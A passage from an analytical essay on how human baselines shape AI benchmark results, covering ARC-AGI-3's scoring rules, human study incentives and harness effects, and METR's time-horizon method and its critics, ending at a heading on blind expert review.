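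Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The test taker can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nothing moves until the test taker acts. The test taker is not told the rules or the goal. The games use no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on ideas that people grasp early in life, such as that objects persist, that they can block one another, and that some seem to pursue aims. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the test taker learned in earlier ones.

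These choices address several problems that undermine other benchmarks. Professional knowledge should not help, and random play should almost never work. The developers' limit for random play was one success in 10,000 tries at a level, except on the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In one public game, random play wins that level once in 355 tries. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition.

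### The human study

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the paper reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants varied in age, job and level of education, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants got about $130 for attending plus $5 for every game they solved.

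The study is unusually careful in two ways. First, under the first-run rule, each person got one attempt at each game, which they had never seen, although they could restart the level they were on. The result therefore includes the effort of learning the game, which the benchmark is supposed to measure. Second, people and models got the same information. Both were told which actions were available but not that this was an ARC test, and both got the same short prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

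People and agents are less well matched on time and incentives. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30, whereas agents can reason for any length of time between moves, because only moves count. Mainly to save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The paper argues that this hardly affects scores, since a level that took five times the human number of actions would earn only 4% anyway. That is true of the level itself, but the levels come in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 presumably never gets to try level 3, while a person who had used as many moves could carry on.

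Participants received the $5 bonus for solving a game, however many moves they took, but the benchmark scores efficiency in moves. Someone short of time might sensibly click around to see what happens instead of stopping to think. Some participants did replay levels to improve their efficiency, but people would probably have used fewer moves if they had known that moves counted.

The bonus may also have encouraged people to give up. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved game, so they could earn the most by leaving hard games early. The paper reports that a few raced through the games, dropping the harder ones to try as many easy ones as possible. It attributes this to a misunderstanding of the incentives, but these participants seem to have understood them correctly. Although the foundation excluded their sessions, milder versions of the same behaviour may remain in the data.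 The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed.

### How the score works, and why it changed

The score for a level compares the number of actions the agent took with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule, which in symbols is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the baseline. The square makes waste expensive, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. (The equation printed in the paper applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32. The paper's own text and the current documentation both put the maximum at 1.15.)

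The baseline h used to be the second-best player on the level. It is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number completed it. The cap used to be 100%.

Suppose five people complete a level, in 14, 20, 28, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 20 and the new one is 28. An agent that takes 35 actions used to get (20/35)², or 33%, and now gets (28/35)², or 64%. Other agents would fare as follows:

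| Agent's actions | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 115% |
| 28 | 51% | 100% |
| 35 | 33% | 64% |
| 56 | 13% | 25% |

A game's score is an average over its levels, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it was.

ARC Prize changed the rule because of what it saw in people's games and in nearly a million results the public had submitted. In at least one level, a blind early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. With the second-best player as the standard, bad luck at that point dominated the score, however well the player did afterwards. Messick would call this construct-irrelevant variance, because luck was affecting a score that should reflect reasoning. The problem might not have been visible in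 agents' results alone, since nearly all the agents were failing for other reasons.

The other problem was that players who easily beat the baseline on almost every level could still score below 100%. In a five-level game, for example, someone might do much better than the baseline on four levels and get 64% on level 3. Under the old cap, the game score is (1 + 2 + 0.64 × 3 + 4 + 5)/15, or 93%. With a cap of 115%, the four good levels make up for the bad one, and the score is 100%. ARC Prize explains a perfect score as meaning that the AI was at least as efficient as the median human on every level, but with the higher cap this is no longer strictly true.

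The two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. One reason may be that the baseline didn't change on many of the hardest levels. If only two or three people complete a level, the median under this rule is the second-best player, as before. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the last level.

The "median human" on a level is the median of only the people who completed it. Ten people played the public game ft09, and four finished it. On its last level, the "median human" is the third-best of the ten.

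### "Humans can solve 100%"

The foundation's headline result is that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. The result doesn't show that anyone solved all the games, or that a typical person solves most of them.

ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games give a very different impression. People fully solved the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. According to the paper, the private games, on which the foundation scores commercial models, are significantly harder for both people and AI, so the rate there is probably lower.

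People would therefore score below 100% on the benchmark's own scale. In ft09, which has six levels, four of the ten players completed all six, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Even if all ten had been perfectly efficient, the cap on scores for unfinished games would have limited their average to 46%.

Both statements are accurate, but they have different uses. The 100% shows that the tasks are possible, and two successes per task are enough to show that. Judging whether an agent is better or worse than people requires a figure like the 42%. A chart that puts an agent's average next to "Human 100%" compares one test taker with the best results of a panel. The equivalent figure for AI would be the share of games that at least two of ten different agents can solve.

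The foundation had the same problem with ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, which uses static puzzles instead of games. Its leaderboard gave a human panel 100%, just above the 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, pointed out that the two scores measure different things. The 98% was the score of one person who had attempted all 100 tasks, while the 100% meant that at least two people had solved each task, or part of it. On the 120 tasks that the foundation used to score AI systems, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, so the average person scored 53% or less. By that standard, GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had already outscored the average person, although the leaderboard still showed them far behind the human panel.

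The post also gives two possible reasons why people did so badly. Some puzzles may have more than one reasonable answer, so even a perfect solver would lose points. Others may need a lucky idea, and these can pass the two-solver rule by chance. The second concern also applies to ARC-AGI-3. If only one person in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is about 26%. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, so a few such games probably got in.

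The post also suggests that the pay rule, again $5 per solution within 90 minutes, discouraged people from persisting. Online workers on ARC-AGI-1, whose pay depended much less on success, had averaged 64% to 76%, but their puzzles were easier, so the comparison is weak evidence. If the pay rule did discourage persistence, the 42% and the 53% both understate what people can do when they try.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

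When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the private games for commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. People clearly succeeded where the agents failed but, as usual, it was uncertain whether the models' ability or the test itself explained the gap.

The paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of the game tr87 with no special harness, and 97.1% with a harness that a team at Duke University had built using other games. On bp35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. So the model could read the grid and control the game but lacked a good strategy, which the harness's designers had supplied for some games but not others. The foundation concluded that its official scores should not use purpose-built harnesses, because the scores would also reflect the designers' intelligence.

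By July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.78%. Its developer found this odd, as the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and was failing at two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to memory. Models like Sol reason in hidden text before they reply. The official harness carried the visible reply forward to the next move and dropped the hidden reasoning. OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called compaction, that condenses a conversation when it gets long. On the game cd82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings, Sol completed all six. (Eight of the 11 people who tried it had done so too.)

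The Decoder reported the new score as 38.3%, ahead of the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just reached, but the two figures probably come from different games. Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, which fits Sol's 7.78% on the private games. The 38.3% is about three times Sol's score on the easier public games, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) list as 13.33% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and anyone could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but thought it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost.

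In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on the private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the original set-up the Standard harness and the one with retained reasoning and compaction the Provider Adapter. It gives results for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
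| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered much more than reasoning effort. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Astra's score of 62.7% is the one to compare with Sol's 7.8%. News coverage widely used Astra's 99.9% instead, which came from a different harness than Sol's score. Even 62.7% is an eightfold improvement in about six weeks.

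In the standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This odd result may help to explain the others. One possible reason for it is that a model without hidden reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. A little hidden reasoning may be worse than none if the model loses it after every move.

### Which harness matches the human condition

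People in the study remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the Provider Adapter is clearly closer to their situation in this respect. Under the Standard harness, the model is like someone who forgets the game after every move and has only a note from a moment ago. Firestone's "species-fair" comparisons are meant to remove this kind of constraint, unless coping with this memory loss is part of the ability being tested, and nothing in the foundation's four-part definition suggests that it is.

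The model also has a memory advantage over people. ARC Prize notes that people had no scratch pad, whereas both harnesses let the model work in text that stays exactly as it wrote it. Astra made good use of this by inventing a compact notation for objects, coordinates and planned moves, which it carried from turn to turn. A person who has to hold a dozen coordinates in mind will forget some of them. So the standard harness gives the model less memory than people have in one respect and more in another, and the adapter removes only the first difference. Giving the human participants pencil and paper would be an easy way to find out how much the second one matters.

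The foundation defends the Standard harness on other grounds. It gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The first reason supports using the harness to rank models against each other, but not to compare them with people, who never used that interface. The foundation now reports both scores, which seems right, since they measure different things.

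Some harnesses give agents tools or extra attempts that people didn't have. In one setup, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built search tools and simulators for individual games. ARC Prize says those results describe the model and its tools together, because people couldn't run code. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and uses that program to plan. They also used another model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. Human participants had one attempt per game and couldn't replace a low score with another person's.

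Prior exposure is the hardest condition to judge. The human participants hadn't seen any of the games beforehand, although they played about nine in a session and will have got used to the format. Astra came out six months after the public games and could have been trained on them or on imitations. The foundation has seen signs of such training before. During a test on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones for this reason, which makes memorised solutions unlikely, but an outsider can't rule out that Astra had practised on games of the same general style.

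### What it means to beat the median human

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually carries out the solution about as efficiently as people do. It had expected a gap in efficiency between people and AI to remain even after agents could solve the games.

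This is strong evidence for a fairly specific claim: Astra, using its own provider's memory settings, can learn how an unfamiliar game with fixed rules works and win it in fewer moves than the typical member of the public who wins. The weaknesses of the human baseline do little to undermine this claim. People might have used fewer moves if they had known that moves counted, but a gap of about half leaves some room for error, and excluding the people who got stuck makes the baseline harder to beat.

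"As efficiently as a human" refers only to moves here, because the foundation chose them as the benchmark's one measure of efficiency. That choice is generous to a system that can think for as long as it likes between moves. The score also ignores cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human participants about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

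The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, their rules never vary and each has a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. The test therefore covers only part of what general intelligence involves, a problem known as construct underrepresentation. The same limits applied in March, when scores below 1% served as evidence of a wide gap between AI and general intelligence. The two readings are compatible, since failing a narrow test can reveal a missing ability, and a model that passes may still lack others. But part of what was missing for Sol turned out to be a memory setting, and the same may have been true of the models tested in March.

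*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter, according to results the foundation released on December 4. Tufa Labs won the foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. A year earlier, the same team had won a preview contest on three hidden games with 12.58%. Competition entries are built to play these games, so their scores partly reflect their designers' preparation, and a participant who hasn't prepared isn't a fair comparison.

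The foundation hasn't reported using its human data to test whether the games measure agentic intelligence in people. That would require checking whether people who score well on an established reasoning test, or who are known to learn unfamiliar systems quickly, need fewer moves than everyone else.

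## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

While ARC Prize uses people to set a standard of efficiency, METR uses them to measure how hard each task is. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then worked out the task length at which an agent failed half the time. They call this length the agent's time horizon. It is measured in human working time, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster.

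### From human times to a time horizon

The 170 tasks come from three collections. The 97 from HCAST are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between a minute and 30 hours. The seven from RE-Bench are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR wrote another 66 that take a few seconds each, so that it could measure models as weak as GPT-2. In one of these, the test taker picks out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute HCAST task, the test taker writes a program that converts data between formats, using rules inferred from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies thirtyfold.

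METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. On HCAST they worked in the same environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 2, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 3.8 hours, compared with an ordinary mean of 4.7. People's times tend to differ by multiples, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. (RE-Bench works differently. METR sets the length at eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score people reached in about that time.)

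Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's human time, and *h* and β are numbers estimated separately for each agent. When *t* = *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β is the steepness of the decline. Solving for *t* gives the task length at which the agent should succeed with any probability *p*:

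*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For an agent with *h* = 120 minutes and β = 0.87, the term in brackets is 1/4 when *p* = 0.8, and 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.87) is about 24 minutes. METR would therefore expect an agent with a two-hour horizon to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take people 24 minutes. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, but there is little reason to trust that figure. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of them faulty.

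β depends on the units. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* states it per doubling of task length and gives a typical value of about 0.6. That is the same slope as in the example, since 0.87 × ln 2 is 0.60, and it means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Putting 0.6 straight into the formula above would give an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, half the right answer.

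In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

### Do people and agents find the same tasks hard?

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents. This could have turned out to be false. If people quickly finished the tasks that agents found hardest, agents' success rate would stay the same or rise as human completion time increased. If the order of difficulty is similar for people and agents, that is some evidence that the tasks make similar demands on both.

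Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But the tasks took people anywhere from one second to many hours, and almost any measure of difficulty would rank picking out a file as easier than writing code for a graphics processor.

The relation between human completion time and difficulty for AI is weaker over narrower ranges. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The estimated difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relation was close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

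A possible reason is that, in METR's recordings of tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 10-minute task and a 5-minute task may differ mostly in how much there is to read.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human completion time alone determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have had roughly a 50% chance of passing each of these tasks. Six runs would then all have had the same result on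 only about 3% of tasks, rather than about two thirds.

A 50% horizon mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, so it is a poor guide to whether trying again will help. It also violates measurement invariance, because some tasks favour agents and others favour people of the same overall ability, and these tasks can't be identified from human completion time.

Kwa and colleagues looked for one source of these differences by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource that the test taker can waste. Among HCAST tasks that take people the same amount of time, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR chose the factors partly because they seemed likely to trouble the models of the time, so this figure probably overstates the effect. Still,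 messiness appears to hurt agents' performance more than people's. The average task scored only 3.2 out of 16, whereas METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Even a perfect match in ordering may partly reflect the number of chances to make a mistake. Tasks that take longer generally have more steps, so anyone who makes occasional mistakes will fail longer tasks more often, whatever abilities the steps require.

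### Where the relation fails

METR's domain study applied the method to existing benchmarks in other fields, including mathematics contests, science questions and computer use. It excluded benchmarks where, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (β below 0.25).

Success on questions about videos depended only weakly on video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspected that irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger relation, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records the length of the relevant segments. Success fell by less than one percentage point per doubling of that length, and the result was compatible with no decline. But nobody had timed people on these questions. A viewer who can skip through an hour-long video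 may find the answer in two minutes, so these results may only show that video length is a bad substitute for human completion time.

On SWE-Lancer, the set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a job's price. This result is harder to explain, because price ought to reflect the hours a job takes and the work resembles HCAST's. Prices could depend on the client's budget or urgency as much as on hours. In the note, the METR author calls price a decent proxy for engineering time but still does not know why the relation fails.

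On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with expert time estimates, the relation between expert time and model success looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers most of the questions correctly, those it misses may be hard for reasons unrelated to how long an expert needs, or may have incorrect answer keys.

Excluding such benchmarks makes sense for calculating horizons, since a horizon means little when task length doesn't predict success. But the remaining benchmarks can't show that length predicts success in general, because METR selected them for that relation. Among the benchmarks it kept, horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. OSWorld tests this kind of computer use, and its developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of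 a sample of failures. Human times on these tasks barely reflect how difficult clicking is for agents, because people click without thinking.

### What happens to the failed attempts

METR's task-difficulty scale depends on the people it timed. For HCAST and RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues had 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded. They did not use the failed attempts, almost half of the total, to calculate task lengths.

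METR gives two reasons for leaving them out. Estimating how success depends on time for every task would take far more attempts than it could afford, and many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong speciality. The pay scheme also encouraged people to make a quick guess or give up, since they could then move on to a task where they expected to earn more. (ARC Prize's bonus had a similar flaw.)

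Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. METR mostly stopped people at eight hours, so its successful times for the two tasks would be about the same. The 100-hour attempts would count as failures.

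Where it has the data, METR's domain study accounts for failures by estimating the average total hours of work needed if one person after another tried the task until somebody succeeded. If each attempt takes four hours and half succeed, the estimate is eight hours instead of four. METR didn't apply this method to its own tasks because it considers so many of the failures irrelevant. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The same increase would raise the two-hour horizon in the worked example to between roughly 2 hours 34 minutes and 2 hours 56 minutes.

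One can also calculate a time horizon for the baseliners, treating them as an agent. METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task and expected a horizon of about eight hours, but the result was around 1.5 hours. By that measure, o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals in early 2025, but METR considers the human figure artificially low because of the incentives. That may well be right, in which case METR's human data can be used to rank tasks by difficulty but not to measure how reliable people are.

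### Whose hours the horizon counts

A person who knows a project well can fix it much faster than an outsider. METR had contractors and the maintainers of one of its own code repositories work on the same issues, then had maintainers score the results as they would score a colleague's work. Four issues have times for both groups:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Difference |
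|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9-2 (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

METR summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer. The low end comes from an attempt that still needed changes before a maintainer could accept it.

Agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. Issue 11, for example, required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, but three models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

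If the ratio, which ranges from 5 to 18, applied in the worked example, the agent's 50% horizon of 120 minutes would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time, and its 80% horizon to about 1.4 to 5 minutes. This adjustment is probably too large for METR's main tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge.

The four issues also fit a different pattern, in which contractors need a roughly constant extra hour or so to find their way around the codebase. In the table, contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers, and these differences vary much less than the ratios. If so, the agent's 120 minutes would correspond to between 27 and 56 minutes of a maintainer's time, and the correction would matter little for a 20-hour task.

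Some SWE-bench Verified tasks support the idea that unfamiliarity with the code adds a constant delay rather than lengthening every task by a constant ratio. Four tasks that the benchmark estimated at under 15 minutes for an engineer who knew the code took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. Ten tasks are too few to settle the matter, and very large projects may need far more than an hour of familiarisation. The distinction matters because a constant delay would change the growth rate of horizons, while a constant ratio would not. On SWE-bench Verified, where the times assume familiarity with the code, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks.

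METR also noticed that contractors and agents struggled for different reasons. Contractors often had to look up unfamiliar tools. The agents could already use the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Both groups had more difficulty with the issues than maintainers did, so a correlation between their results would have looked like evidence that they struggled for the same reasons.

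### The longest tasks

Human timing data is scarcest for tasks of the length that the best models can now complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the times for the rest are estimates.

The HCAST contributor says METR based one of these estimates mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, because no baseliner finished the contributor's task. The contributor and the tester would both earn more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor reports being honest but worries about others who faced the same incentive. METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

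METR later compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three. These errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose times are too long by chance. One correction for this noise lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about a third, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

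METR's time horizons contain errors in both directions, and the net effect is unknown. Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, while noise and inexperienced contractors make tasks look longer.

### The critics and METR's replies

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that flaws in METR's human baselines leave the measure almost worthless. METR had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, but it described the results as the times "humans" need. It also paid them by the hour, so those who worked slowly earned more.

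The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the complaint that hourly pay rewarded slow work is weaker than it looks. According to Witkin, the fastest person to finish a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. On a task averaging four hours, that is four extra hours' pay. Someone with a one-in-three chance of being fastest would expect to gain 1.3 hours' pay from trying, which is more than they would get by dawdling for an hour. The incentive to abandon hard tasks seems more serious, but it shortens the measured task lengths rather than inflating them.

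METR usually responds that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If all the human times are five times too long, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin replies that the error may grow with task length. Specialists might barely beat METR's times on short tasks but finish long ones much faster, in which case true progress would be slower than the graph indicates.

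GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and o3's of 110 minutes are 11.7 doublings apart. If the human completion times are right at the bottom of the scale but five times too long at the top, o3's true horizon was 22 minutes. That leaves 9.4 doublings over the same years and raises the doubling time from about 7 months to 8.5. Witkin's objection is correct in principle, but an error of this size would only modestly change the long-run trend.

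Over shorter periods, errors in the human completion times can greatly change the estimated doubling time. On the newer suite, horizons rose from about two hours for o3 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 roughly ten months later, doubling every four months. If the human times for the long tasks are twice what they should be and Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours, the doubling time was more than six months, and most of the apparent acceleration disappears. The METR author concedes this point and credits it to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

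Witkin also notes that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and predicts that proper intervals would be enormous. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included this uncertainty and widened the intervals for horizons by only 14%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the reanalysis deals mainly with random error. If METR's baseliners as a group were faster or slower than the right comparison group by as much as individuals typically differ, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

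The last of Witkin's main objections is that solutions to about a third of HCAST tasks are public, so models may have memorised them. METR has since recalculated horizons using only private tasks. Most models' results changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by about 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the recalculation left out five or six RE-Bench tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation.

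The HCAST contributor had tried a similar check on the original data by leaving out every task with an estimated time, and the trend hardly changed. That result is less reassuring now than it was in 2025. Agents then failed nearly all the long tasks, so errors in the lengths of those tasks made little difference, but success on them now determines the leading models' scores.

A METR researcher, replying to the contributor, ranked the paper's claims by confidence. METR is most confident that its tasks show some exponential trend, less confident in the doubling time, even less confident in individual models' time horizons, and least confident that any of these results apply to real software work. Later evidence supports that order.

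### Measuring agents against the baseliners' reliability

A 50% horizon measures an agent against a fixed success rate, but people's success rates also vary with task length. One reanalysis instead uses a logistic curve of success against task length for METR's human baseliners, including their failed attempts, and finds the length at which an agent's curve crosses it. On tasks shorter than that, the agent succeeds more often than the baseliners did.

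GPT-5's success-rate curve crossed the human one at about 4.5 hours, beyond the model's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The baseliners did better on longer tasks because their success rate declined more slowly, with a slope of 0.39 per doubling of task length, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.

The method broke down for Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope was 0.40. The two lines were nearly parallel, so they met only at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. That number is meaningless, and the reanalysis doesn't take it literally. The result supports a more modest conclusion, that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's baseliners on tasks of every length in the suite.

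That conclusion depends almost entirely on how hard the baseliners tried. Their curve gives them a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would have succeeded 50% of the time, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 falls from 845,000 years to 36 minutes. We can't determine from METR's existing data which rate is closer to the truth, because too few well-motivated people have attempted the long tasks. The ordinary 50% horizon avoids this problem by using only the baseliners' successful attempts, but that also means it can't show whether an agent is better than a person.

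### The measure in 2026

By early 2026 the best models were passing most of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

At this end of the scale, the result also depends on the shape of the curve, so a long horizon can partly reflect mistakes on short tasks. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, which is extremely unlikely under the logistic curve for such a strong model. Fitting these failures makes the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task time. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

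On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

METR published a new suite in November. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom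 America, 2026) says the added tasks are "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. Where these times are estimates rather than timed attempts, they extend the scale without testing whether people and agents still find the same tasks hard.

The update also includes work that has no automatic grader. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work like this, human completion time is not much help, because someone first has to decide whether the result is any good.

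## Blind expert review of human and agent work

When no program can measure the quality of a piece of work, benchmark developers can ask people who do that kind of work for a living to judge it. In a blind review, these experts judge work by people and by agents without knowing which is which. They rate its quality, whereas the judges in a Turing test guess who is human. Hiding the source keeps an expert's opinion of AI from affecting the verdict.

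Blind review can also check a benchmark that already has an automatic grader. If experts reject much of the work that the grader passed, the score overstates what the agent can do. The human work in the review serves as a check on the experts. If they also reject good human work, some of their rejections of agent work must come from strictness or chance.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

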